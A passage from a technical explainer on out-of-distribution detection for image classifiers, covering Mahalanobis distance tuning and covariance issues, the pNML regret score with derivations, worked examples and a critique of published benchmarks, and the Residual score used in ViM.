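|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9% / 67.5% | 99.1% / 3.6% | 95.5% / 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 91.0% / 55.3% | 99.5% / 2.9% | 99.0% / 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.0% / 54.6% | 99.7% / 1.1% | 99.5% / 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5% / 79.7% | 98.4% / 8.1% | 84.4% / 58.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 77.2% / 79.6% | 98.2% / 9.1% | 87.9% / 29.7% |
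| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.8% / 81.2% | 98.2% / 9.1% | 82.3% / 43.4% |

The detector still beats MSP in every case, but with CIFAR-100 its FPR95 is three to seven times as high as when it was tuned on the OOD set used for testing. Much of its performance in the harder cases evidently came from that tuning.

Weights tuned on the wrong OOD set can perform even worse. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tuned the detector on SVHN and tested it on TinyImageNet and LSUN. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC dropped to 58.4% on TinyImageNet and to 43.4% on LSUN, the latter below the 50% expected from guessing. Detectors tuned on TinyImageNet or LSUN and tested on SVHN lost much less accuracy, with AUROCs of 90.9% and 92.5% respectively.

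In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tuned the method without OOD images. They gave every layer the same weight and chose the $\varepsilon$ that brought ID images closest to their classes. For a DenseNet (another convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, performance dropped very little, with an AUROC of about 98% on all three OOD sets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, however, AUROC on SVHN fell from 97.2% to 89.9% and FPR95 rose from 17.5% to 56.7%.

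Their results also raise a doubt about the test images. On LSUN, the same CIFAR-100 detector had an AUROC of 96.6% when the scenes were shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, but only 81.2% when they were cropped to that size. Lee and colleagues used shrunken versions of both LSUN and TinyImageNet, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from OpenOOD because they contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. A detector that uses early layers may well be responding to traces of the resizing. Hsu and colleagues also tested larger photographs, with 173 kinds of object as ID data. AUROC was still above 99% on random noise, but on photographs of 172 other kinds of object it was 53.6%, against 75.1% for MSP.

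Most later work has dropped both additions. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) sets $\varepsilon$ to zero when no OOD samples are available, on the grounds that there is no principled way to choose it, although Hsu and colleagues' rule is a candidate. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the weighted layers because learning the weights requires OOD data. In 2025, Müller and Hein wrote that the field had moved to using only the last layer's features.

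Another, simpler reason is that the extra layers often make detection worse on large problems. Wang and colleagues tested BiT with ImageNet-1K as ID data. The last features alone gave an average AUROC of 86.6% over four OOD sets, but including lower layers cut it to 56%, below the 77.3% of MSP. They point to a similar result in *MOS*, where the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 62.0% over a partly different group of sets and only 46.3% on iNaturalist. It also took 145 minutes to score 60,000 images there, compared with 3 minutes for MSP.

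Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNets on all four of their standard benchmarks. Each cell in this table gives the near-OOD AUROC first, then the far-OOD AUROC.

| ID data | MSP | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 84.2% / 89.7% | 60.4% / 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 46.3% / 66.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% / 90.1% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 54.3% / 69.3% |
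| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% / 85.2% | 55.4% / 74.3% | 49.7% / 67.5% |

Even the last-layer version is worse than MSP throughout, so its success on BiT doesn't carry over to every convolutional network.

Lower layers sometimes help. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, the multi-layer version was the best method overall. The paper attributes this to early layers responding to edges, shapes and colours, where a change in imaging conditions is likely to show up. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) advises caution with the multi-layer results on that benchmark. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, a plain average of the distances over several blocks gives a better signal than the last layer, and computing this average needs no OOD data.

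### Estimating the covariance

Sharing one covariance matrix ignores differences in shape between classes, but separate matrices are hard to estimate. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, and BiT has 2,048 features. The differences of 1,200 points from their mean span at most 1,199 directions, so each class would have an estimated variance of zero in at least 849 directions, and its matrix would have no inverse. A thousand such matrices would also take up nearly 17 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 17 megabytes for one.

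ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, so the inverse would exist, but it would be a poor estimate. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the smallest variance estimated from 1,200 points would be about 0.04. The score would exaggerate deviations in that direction by a factor of 25. With all 1.2 million training images in one shared matrix, the smallest estimate would be about 0.95. With the 200,000 images that Wang and colleagues used, it would still be about 0.88 for these 768 features and 0.81 for BiT's 2,048.

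A shared matrix can still cause numerical problems. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried the method with 1,000 classes, they repeatedly got NaN ("not a number") errors, which they attributed to high condition numbers. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. It is 25 in the worked example, but real features may include some that hardly vary or nearly duplicate others, which makes the smallest eigenvalue close to zero. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so if the condition number exceeds roughly ten million, the smallest eigenvalues are mostly rounding error and can even be negative. Other groups have since computed the score at the same scale, so careful numerical work can avoid the problem.

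One remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the eigenvalues above a small cutoff and gives all other directions a weight of zero. This avoids the errors, but it also ignores any change in those directions. If the third feature in the worked example had never varied in training, H would score 0, even though a change in a feature that was constant in training should be among the strongest signs that an input is out-of-distribution.

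Shrinkage keeps such directions by raising the small eigenvalues. The simplest form adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) uses $10^{-5}$. This would lower H's score in the worked example only from 100 to 99.9, but it would cut the weight of a direction with a variance of $10^{-6}$ from a million to about 91,000. The right constant therefore depends on the scale of the features, and a very large one would turn the score into an ordinary Euclidean distance.

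Outliers among the training features can also distort the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) observes that they stretch it towards some OOD points, which makes those points look closer. Suppose one of the 50 training points in class A had a third feature of 1, like H. The variance of that feature would roughly double, and H's score would drop from 100 to about 49.

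### Directions that the classifier hardly uses

Kamoi and Kobayashi wondered why the method works, since they considered it implausible that all classes share one covariance. A linear last layer compares features with class weights mainly by their angle, so the features of each class tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction, and classes spread in different directions can't have the same covariance. They showed this with a digit classifier with two-dimensional features, where the fitted ellipses match the classes badly.

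They suspected that the score works because of an effect that occurs only in high dimensions. The formula divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, so a direction with little variance gets a large weight. In a network with hundreds of features, a few directions contain nearly all the variance and most of what the classifier needs. The many other directions may still help detect an unusual input, even if they don't help tell the classes apart.

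Their test network was a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10. They sorted the directions by variance and first checked how much each group contributes to classification. A logistic regression had an accuracy of 94.1% on all 512 directions and the same accuracy on only the first 9. On the other 503 its accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. They call the cutoff at 9 arbitrary, but it suits ten classes well, because the means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions around their overall average.

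They then split the distance the same way, using SVHN as the OOD set. They also tried a "marginal" version, which ignores the classes and fits one Gaussian to all the training features.

| Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nearest class, all directions | 93.92% |
| Nearest class, directions 1–9 | 88.09% |
| Nearest class, directions 10–512 | 94.05% |
| Marginal, all directions | 93.92% |
| Marginal, directions 10–512 | 93.94% |
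| Euclidean | 89.33% |

The low-variance directions alone work as well as the whole distance, and the class labels add almost nothing. With perturbed images and all layers included, the marginal version, which ignores class labels, reached 99.10%, compared with 99.14% for the original.

The classification test and the nearest-class rows use slightly different directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi note that they sorted the directions for the classification test without subtracting the class means, so the test corresponds to the marginal distance. The most direct comparison is therefore between 20.5% accuracy and 93.94% AUROC, which are for the same 503 directions. This comparison is still strong evidence for their explanation, at least for this network and this OOD set.

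H in the worked example is the kind of outlier they describe, because it deviates only in a direction with little variance and no weight in the classifier. But the marginal distance can miss outliers that lie between classes. M lies exactly at the overall mean of the training points, (1, 1, 0), so its marginal distance is 0, while T's is 0.9. The point halfway between the classes would therefore look more familiar than a typical member of class A. F still gets 40 and H 100.9. The labels matter for OOD inputs that fall between classes, and the house numbers apparently include few of those.

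If the Mahalanobis distance mostly uses information that the classifier ignores, combining it with a score based on the classifier's output should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by adding ODIN to the logistic regression. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tuned on SVHN, the AUROC on LSUN was 81.1% for ODIN, 86.1% for the original Mahalanobis system and 98.4% for the two together. With CIFAR-100, the combination reached only 51.9% on the same test, about the same as ODIN alone.

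In newer networks, the most useful directions vary by model. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, computed the distance for a range of pretrained vision models, using varying numbers of either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance directions. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K had its best FPR95 with mainly the low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi would predict. Some other models needed only a few high-variance directions, and others needed nearly all directions. A large average gap between ID and OOD inputs in each direction did not guarantee a low FPR95. One version of BEiT v2, another transformer, had larger gaps than a second version in many directions but detected OOD images no better.

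## pNML: how much one new label could change the prediction

The Mahalanobis distance depends on where the features lie but not on what the classifier predicts from them. pNML (predictive normalized maximum likelihood) uses both. It is based on how the model's prediction would change if the model were retrained with the test input included. Suppose someone adds the test input to the training set with the label "cat", refits the model, and checks how much probability the new model gives "cat" for that input. They then do the same with "dog" and every other label. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the rest of the training data keeps the probability of "dog" from rising much. For an input unlike the training data, the other examples constrain the prediction very little, so the refitted model may give a high probability to almost any label that was added.

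### The genie and the regret

Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, turned this question into a measure of reliability. They score a prediction by its log-loss, $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability given to the true label $y$. They assume nothing about how the data arose, so they have no true distribution to compare the prediction with and instead use a reference learner called the genie.

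The genie knows the test input's true label, but it must use a model from the same class as the ordinary learner. It must pick the model that best fits all $N+1$ points together, without knowing which one is the test input. If it could fit the test input alone, a flexible class would contain a model that gives the true label a probability near 1, whatever the label was, and no learner without the label could match that.

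Write $\hat p_y$ for the probability of label $y$ after refitting with that label. The regret is the extra log-loss of a prediction $q$ compared with the genie:

$$R(q, y) = -\log q(y) + \log \hat p_y = \log \frac{\hat p_y}{q(y)}$$

The learner doesn't have $y$, so it chooses $q$ to make the largest possible regret as small as it can. The solution is to divide the refitted probabilities by their sum:

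$$q(y) = \frac{\hat p_y}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j \hat p_j, \qquad \Gamma = \log K$$

With this choice, $\hat p_y / q(y)$ equals $K$ for every label, so the regret is $\log K$ whichever label is true. The probabilities in any other prediction must also sum to one, so at least one label gets less than $\hat p_y/K$. If that label is the true one, the regret exceeds $\log K$, so no other prediction has a smaller worst-case regret.

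For example, suppose the model gives the added label a probability of 0.9 after refitting with "cat", 0.5 with "dog" and 0.1 with "lorry". These probabilities add up to 1.5 rather than 1 because they come from three different models. pNML divides each by 1.5 to predict 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. OOD detection uses only the regret $\Gamma$, which is $\log 1.5$, or 0.41.

The regret is never negative because the sum $K$ is at least 1. The original model already fits the training data as well as possible, so refitting it with an added label cannot lower that label's probability. $K$ is at most the number of classes $C$, which it reaches only if each label gets a probability of 1 when the model is refitted with it.

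Fogel and Feder credit the normalization to Shtarkov, who applied it to whole sequences in 1987, and to Roos and Rissanen, who had proposed the version for a single next label. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the same equal-regret property for sequences. Fogel and Feder added the comparison with a genie that cannot tell which point is the test point. They concede that this comparison may seem unfair, because the ordinary learner can tell. They also define a version that averages the regret over leaving out each point in turn, but could find only upper bounds for it.

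pNML is attractive for OOD detection because it makes no assumptions about the data. But the theorem only bounds the extra log-loss on the true label, and a picture of a crab has no true label in a classifier without a class for crabs. The theorem also doesn't imply that such a picture will have a high regret. Whether it does depends on the model class and the features, and has to be tested.

### Refitting a real network

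In *Deep pNML*, Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) carried out the refitting almost literally. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). For each test image and each of the ten labels, they then added the image to the training set with that label and trained for another ten epochs. They updated only the last block of layers and the final layer, a total of 37,504 weights. Even so, each test image takes 100 epochs of training, so CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images take a million epochs.

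Accuracy hardly changed, at 91.8%, but the average log-loss fell from 0.194 to 0.167 and its standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.31, because pNML avoids very confident mistakes. The regret also helped identify likely mistakes. On the roughly 70% of test images with the lowest regret, pNML was right 99% of the time.

The OOD test was small, with 100 images of house numbers from SVHN and 100 images of random noise. Bibas and colleagues measured how far apart the ID and OOD scores lie using an average KL divergence between the two histograms, and did not report AUROC. On noise, the divergence was 3.58 for the regret and 0.79 for MSP. On SVHN, it was 2.95 for the regret and 0.70 for a score based on the ratio of the two largest probabilities. These differences are large, but a histogram of 100 images is rough.

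Refitting more of the network did not help. With all layers free to change, the log-loss rose to 0.244, worse than the untouched network's 0.203 in the same comparison. Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, explain that a very expressive model can fit almost any label for the new point while still fitting the training data. The prediction then becomes uniform and the regret high, even on ordinary inputs. They limit this by penalizing models far from the original one. Their method also replaces the training set with an approximate distribution over the network's weights, so that each refit involves just one data point. This needs much less computation, but it still requires an optimization for every label.

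### From refitting to leverage

A linear model does not need to be refit. In *A New Look at an Old Problem*, Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) showed this for least-squares regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features.

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training feature vectors. The leverage of a new vector $z$ is

$$h = z^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{(u_i^\top z)^2}{\eta_i}$$

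where $u_i$ and $\eta_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the correlation matrix $X^\top X / N$. Leverage is large when $z$ points in a direction where the training vectors have little energy. Statisticians have long used it to find outliers in regression. Its average over the training points themselves is exactly $d/N$, the number of features divided by the number of points.

Suppose the original model predicts $\hat y$ for $z$, and someone adds $z$ to the training set with the value $y$. The least-squares solution then changes by $(X^\top X + zz^\top)^{-1} z\,(y-\hat y)$. Multiplying by $z^\top$ gives the change in the prediction at $z$, and the matrix inversion lemma simplifies it:

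$$\hat y \;\to\; \hat y + \kappa\,(y - \hat y), \qquad \kappa = h - \frac{h^2}{1+h} = \frac{h}{1+h}$$

So $\kappa$ is the fraction of the gap between the old prediction and the new value that the prediction moves. It moves by about 1% of the gap when the leverage is 0.01, by half when the leverage is 1, and by 90% when the leverage is 9. The remaining error is $(y-\hat y)/(1+h)$. With a Gaussian noise model, integrating the refitted densities over all possible values of $y$ gives $K = 1+h$, and the regret is $\log(1+h)$.

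In the worked example, the three features have average squares of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.01 over 100 training points, so $X^\top X$ has 225, 225 and 1 on its diagonal. The average leverage is 0.03. H, the hidden outlier at (2, 0, 1), has a leverage of $4/225 + 1$, or about 1.02. Its third feature contributes most of this, because the squares of that feature over all 100 training points add up to only 1, the same as H's square alone. Adding H to the training set would so move the prediction at H about half of the way to H's label.

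Apart from the factor $N$, leverage is a squared Mahalanobis distance measured from the origin, with the correlation matrix in place of the covariance. It needs no class labels and closely resembles the marginal distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi tested. For a classifier, pNML adds a way to combine this distance with the predicted probabilities.

### The one-layer formula

In *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021) treat the last layer of a trained network as a separate model and apply the same update to its logits, keeping all earlier layers fixed.

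Let $S = \sum_j e^{l_j}$, so that $p_i = e^{l_i}/S$ and $l_i = \log S + \log p_i$. Someone who adds the input with label $i$ wants $p_i$ to be 1. If $S$ stayed the same, this would require a logit of $\log S$, so the logit falls short by $-\log p_i$. The least-squares update closes a fraction $\kappa$ of that gap:

$$l_i \;\to\; l_i - \kappa \log p_i, \qquad e^{l_i} \;\to\; S\, p_i^{\,1-\kappa}$$

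The other logits do not change, and their exponentials still add up to $S(1-p_i)$. The refitted probability of label $i$ is therefore

$$\hat p_i = \frac{p_i^{\,1-\kappa}}{p_i^{\,1-\kappa} + 1 - p_i} = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_i^{\,\kappa}(1-p_i)}$$

and the OOD score is the logarithm of the sum over all the labels:

$$\Gamma = \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_i^{\,\kappa}(1-p_i)}$$

If $\kappa$ is 0, each refitted probability equals the original one and the regret is $\log 1 = 0$. For small $\kappa$, the formula is approximately a product:

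$$\Gamma \approx \kappa \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)(-\log p_i)$$

The first factor measures how unusual the features are, and the sum measures how undecided the classifier is. $\kappa$ is usually small. A network with a few hundred features and 50,000 training images has an average leverage of around 0.01 or less. A high score therefore usually requires both unusual features and some doubt about the label, since a low value of either factor can offset a high value of the other.

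### The four test points

The table shows the score for the worked example, using the feature vectors at their original lengths.

| Point | Leverage $h$ | $\kappa$ | Refitted probability of A | Refitted probability of B | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, typical | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.9820 | 0.0193 | 0.0013 |
| H, hidden outlier | 1.018 | 0.504 | 0.9822 | 0.1220 | 0.099 |
| M, in between | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.5015 | 0.5015 | 0.0030 |
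| F, distant | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.999994 | 0.000032 | 0.00003 |

The model gives T and H the same probability of class B, 0.018. Adding T to the training data with label B would raise T's probability only to 0.019, while adding H with that label would raise H's to 0.122. H's regret is therefore about 77 times T's, although no score based on the output alone can separate them.

If the features in each class follow a normal distribution, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID points is about 0.007. The detector therefore flags H and accepts the other three. For M, the classifier gives no class a clearly higher probability, but the training data cover the region around M well, so one more label would hardly change the prediction. F has about nine times T's leverage but gets the lowest score of the four because the classifier gives one class a very high probability.

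That confidence can keep the regret low even for a point that deviates as H does. The point (6, 0, 1) is as far out as F and has the same unusual third feature as H. Its leverage is 1.16, but its regret is only 0.0038, so the detector would accept it. Its Mahalanobis distance is 164, larger than that of H or F.

Bibas and colleagues show a similar pattern in real measurements of two iris species, using two features per flower. When the species are easy to separate, the regret is low far from the boundary between them, even where there are no training points, and high in the empty regions near the boundary. When the species overlap, no prediction is confident, and the regret depends mainly on how close the training data are.

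### Fully confident predictions

The paper presents this effect of confidence as a general property, stating that if the network gives one label a probability of 1, the regret is 0 whichever subspace the test vector lies in. This is correct as long as $\kappa$ is below 1, because a label with a very small probability $p_i$ has a refitted probability of roughly $p_i^{1-\kappa}$, which goes to 0 as $p_i$ does.

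But the regret may go to 0 very slowly. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives its top class a probability of 0.999 and each of the others one in a million. If $\kappa$ is 0.9, refitting with any one of the other 999 labels would raise that label's probability to about 0.2. The regret is then about 5.3, close to the highest value the formula can reach.

At $\kappa = 1$ the claim fails altogether. Each term becomes

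$$\frac{p_i}{p_i + p_i(1-p_i)} = \frac{1}{2-p_i}$$

and a label whose probability approaches 0 adds 1/2 to the sum. With 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a regret of $\log(1 + 999/2)$, or 6.2. A completely undecided one also has 6.2. The prediction no longer matters, and every such input looks equally strange. (The paper prints $2-p_i^2$ in the denominator, but its own formula gives $2-p_i$.)

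The value of 1/2 comes from a shortcut in the derivation. The update should give the added label a probability of 1, but it computes the required logit as if $S$ stayed the same. Raising the logit also raises $S$, so a label that started near 0 ends up at about one half. This limits the regret to $\log((C+1)/2)$, below the maximum of $\log C$ in the general theory. An appendix to the paper plots the regret against $\kappa$, with the curve levelling off at $\log C$ for values beyond 6, but $\kappa$ can't exceed 1. With two classes, the highest possible regret is $\log 1.5$, or 58% of the plotted maximum.

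$\kappa$ equals 1 exactly when the test vector has some component outside the span of the training vectors. No training point constrains the model in that direction, so the model can fit any label for the test point without changing its predictions on the training points. Such directions always exist when there are fewer training points than features. They can also exist with a large training set if a feature is zero for every training image, or if one feature is an exact linear combination of others. If there are no such directions, $X^\top X$ has an inverse, $h$ is finite and $\kappa$ stays below 1.

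The jump is abrupt. If the third feature in the worked example had been zero for every training point, H would have $\kappa = 1$ and a regret of 0.40, and so would a point whose third feature was only 0.0001. In practice, what counts as zero depends on rounding errors. With the pseudo-inverse of $X^\top X$ and the ordinary formula for $\kappa$, the new direction would not affect the score, just as it does not affect the Mahalanobis distance computed with a pseudo-inverse.

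In linear regression, the regret is infinite when $\kappa = 1$, because $\log(1+h)$ has no upper limit. *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2021) covers models with more parameters than training points. For that case, *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (Bibas, 2024) describes a remedy that allows only models whose weight norm is no larger than that of the minimum-norm exact solution. The one-layer formula does not limit the weights in this way.

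Even below 1, a confident prediction does not guarantee low regret if feature vectors can have any length. Leverage grows with the square of a vector's length, while the logits grow only in proportion to the length. If F moved outwards from (6, 0, 0), its regret would fall until the first feature reached about 15 and then rise again. At (100, 0, 0) its regret would be 0.012, high enough for F to be flagged.

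### What the formula approximates

The actual method rules out this last case by scaling every feature vector, in training and testing, to a length of 1. Bibas and colleagues did this because they found that OOD images tend to have shorter feature vectors than ID images. Without the scaling, short vectors would have low leverage and look familiar. A drawback is that T and F now have the same leverage and differ only in their probabilities. The scaling also removes the difference in length that they had found between OOD and ID images.

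Scaling also makes large values of $\kappa$ rare. For a test vector that lies entirely along one eigenvector, $\kappa$ reaches one half only if the squared components of all the training vectors in that direction add up to 1 or less. With 50,000 training images, their average must be at most 0.00002. Some networks do have very weak directions. In a DenseNet trained on SVHN, the energy drops by a factor of about a thousand after the first 50 directions. The energy is spread more evenly in networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has far more variety.

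A more basic approximation is that the update assumes a least-squares fit, although these networks were trained by minimizing log-loss. Under log-loss, a training image that the classifier gets right with near certainty does little to constrain the last layer, but $X^\top X$ gives it the same weight as an image whose prediction is still uncertain. The formula may therefore overstate how strongly a large set of easy training images constrains the model.

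The minimax argument still holds with this change of loss, because the proof that normalizing equalizes the regret does not depend on how the refitted probabilities were obtained. Fogel and Feder explicitly allow any training procedure in place of the best fit. The formula therefore gives the exact minimax regret against a weaker genie, one that updates a single logit by a least-squares rule. The argument does not show whether this genie resembles a retrained network.

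Refitting only the last layer can give a considerably different result from retraining the whole network, which could also learn new features for the added image. With the features fixed, an OOD input whose features happen to match those of a training class looks ordinary. But Deep pNML did worse when all the layers were free to change, so a more faithful refit would not necessarily make a better detector.

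### The 2021 experiments

Bibas, Feder and Hassner tested the score on 74 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data. The table shows the AUROC for three networks trained on CIFAR-100. The score is compared with MSP on the DenseNet and the ResNet-34, which are ordinary classifiers. It is compared with the energy score on the WideResNet, which had already been trained with the energy method's procedure, using OOD images.

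| OOD images | DenseNet: MSP / pNML | ResNet-34: MSP / pNML | WideResNet: energy / pNML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 82.6% / 96.2% | 79.3% / 90.9% | 96.5% / 96.4% |
| LSUN, cropped | 80.1% / 93.1% | 75.5% / 83.1% | 95.9% / 95.5% |
| LSUN, resized | 70.8% / 96.6% | 75.6% / 83.8% | 80.3% / 94.1% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 76.2% / 95.7% | 79.6% / 85.8% | 79.7% / 87.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 71.6% / 97.4% | 77.1% / 84.4% | 71.4% / 87.0% |
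| iSUN (scenes) | 69.7% / 96.4% | 75.7% / 83.0% | 78.4% / 93.6% |
| Uniform noise | 43.3% / 100% | 85.2% / 98.1% | 97.9% / 99.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.6% / 100% | 45.0% / 86.5% | 92.0% / 99.8% |

On the DenseNet, the gains are very large throughout. For example, with SVHN as the OOD set, FPR95 falls from 73.8% to 20.8%. The gains on the ResNet-34 are mostly about half as large or less, and on the WideResNet pNML is slightly worse than the energy score on two of the eight sets.

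The largest gain, 69.4 points, is on Gaussian noise, where MSP is worse than guessing and ranks the noise as more familiar than real photographs. But two other methods in the same comparison already detect this noise perfectly: the Gram method, which checks correlations between features in many layers, and OECC, which trains the network with OOD images. They also leave less room for improvement than MSP does on harder sets. On the DenseNet, adding pNML raised the AUROC by at most 3.1 points for Gram and 2.2 points for OECC, both on cropped LSUN.

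Resized images are a more serious problem. The resized LSUN and TinyImageNet sets come from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced ODIN. Shrinking the images left visible noise, so Zhang and colleagues exclude these sets from OpenOOD. *CSI* (2020) shows that a score can largely separate such images from the ID data without a neural network. The score adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and compares the total with the average for the training images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its AUROC was 95.7% on resized LSUN and 90.5% on resized ImageNet images, but only 44.1% and 52.8% when the images were resized properly.

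Other detectors also benefit from the noise. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compares several ways of shrinking the LSUN images. Existing detectors had unusually low FPRs when the images were shrunk with nearest-neighbour interpolation, the crude method whose output most resembles the standard resized set.

Comparing the cropped and resized versions of the same two collections shows roughly how much this inflates pNML's gains. On the DenseNet, the average gain over MSP is 16.3 points on cropped images and 25.8 on resized ones. On the WideResNet, the gain over the energy score is 3.6 points on cropped images and 14.7 on resized ones. On the ResNet-34, the gains are similar, at 6.9 points on cropped images and 7.8 on resized ones. The largest improvement on the WideResNet, from 71.4% to 87.0%, is on one of the affected sets, so much of it is probably due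 to the resizing. The gains on the cropped sets are better evidence for pNML, and they are still substantial on ordinary classifiers.

SVHN doesn't have this resizing noise, but it is also a fairly easy test. The pixel-difference score from *CSI* separates it from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 85.9%, only 4 points below MSP's 89.9% with the DenseNet.

A test on larger photographs has a similar weakness. With 30 ImageNet classes as ID data and a ResNet-101, pNML raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 91.2% to 99.5%. But Bibas and colleagues resized all images to 254 by 254 pixels, which enlarged the CIFAR images about eight times in width and height and must have left them very blurred. They also left out the standard near-OOD test for small images, which uses CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, or the reverse. They used the two sets as OOD data only for networks trained on house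 numbers or on ImageNet.

The tables also have no row for leverage alone or for MSP multiplied by leverage, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the pNML formula and how much from using any measure of unusual features.

According to the paper, the method needs "neither additional tunable parameters nor extra data". It has nothing to tune and needs no OOD images or labels, but someone has to run the training images through the network once to compute $X^\top X$. This matrix is small, about 1 megabyte for 512 features. A user who downloads a network without its training data can't apply the method unless the matrix comes with it.

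### Later work

Few independent tests of pNML exist. The broadest, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet. The top group in each setting contained the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. On fine-tuned Vision Transformers, pNML was in some of these top groups for near-OOD images and was among the leading scores for far-OOD images. On VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, the consistent winners were other methods, including the energy score and the maximum logit for near-OOD images.

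The 2021 results, which all came from convolutional networks, would suggest roughly the reverse. But they mainly compared pNML with MSP and ODIN, and many of the 22 scores are newer. Neural collapse may also contribute. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the features of VGG-13 were much closer to full collapse than those of the transformers, which leaves less for feature statistics to add. They classify pNML as an output-based score, although its formula also needs the feature vector.

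Removing the weaker directions from the features before computing each score brought pNML into two more top groups on the convolutional networks. This is surprising because pNML relies on weak directions to find outliers. The explanation may be that some of those directions vary for reasons unrelated to whether an image is OOD.

Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024), in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*, return to refitting the whole network, but they estimate how each added label would change all the weights instead of retraining. They use influence functions, which approximate the effect of one extra data point from the slope and curvature of the training loss. This avoids both restricting the refit to the last layer and using squared error. They report that their method, IF-COMP, consistently matches or beats strong baselines at detecting OOD inputs and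 mislabelled training data, and at producing well-calibrated probabilities.

Bibas has also used the regret to decide which images people should label next, choosing those that most reduce the regret on the test set. This method matched the accuracy of leading methods with 25% fewer labelled images. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) still gives pNML as the optimal predictor for a single next label with no assumptions about the data.

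## The Residual score, and its combination with class scores in ViM

The Mahalanobis distance and pNML weight each direction in feature space according to how far the training features extend along it. The cruder Residual score removes the directions in which the training features have the most energy and measures the length of what is left of the feature vector. If ID features lie mostly in the removed directions, a long remainder suggests an OOD input. Wang and colleagues use this score as a baseline and as one component of ViM (virtual-logit matching), which also uses the logits.

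### From a feature vector to its residual

The removed directions form a subspace, and a subspace always passes through the origin, so the result depends on where the origin is. Wang and colleagues move it to

$$o = -W^{+}b$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the weight matrix. (They write $(W^\top)^{+}$ because they store the matrix the other way round.) Measured from this point, the features give the logits without a bias: $l = W(z-o)$. This can hold exactly for BiT, which has more features than classes. With fewer features than classes, as in ViT-B/16, no single point can in general replace all the biases, so the pseudo-inverse gives the closest fit. The example network has no biases, so its origin stays at zero. With a bias of −2 on both logits, it would move to (1, 1, 0).

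The user then subtracts $o$ from every training feature vector, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $X$ and computes the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. The others become the columns of a matrix $R$, and the score is

$$\text{Residual}(z) = \|R^\top (z-o)\|$$

For BiT, with $D$ = 1,000, this takes about 2.1 million multiplications per image, roughly as many as the last layer. Wang and colleagues estimated the subspace from 200,000 training images.

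In the worked example, $D = 2$ removes the first two features, so the residual is the size of the third. H has a residual of 1, and T, M and F have 0. If the features follow a bell curve, 95% of ID points have a residual below about 0.2, so the detector easily flags H. M and F get the lowest possible score, so they look more familiar than almost any training point.

### NuSA: the same split from the weights

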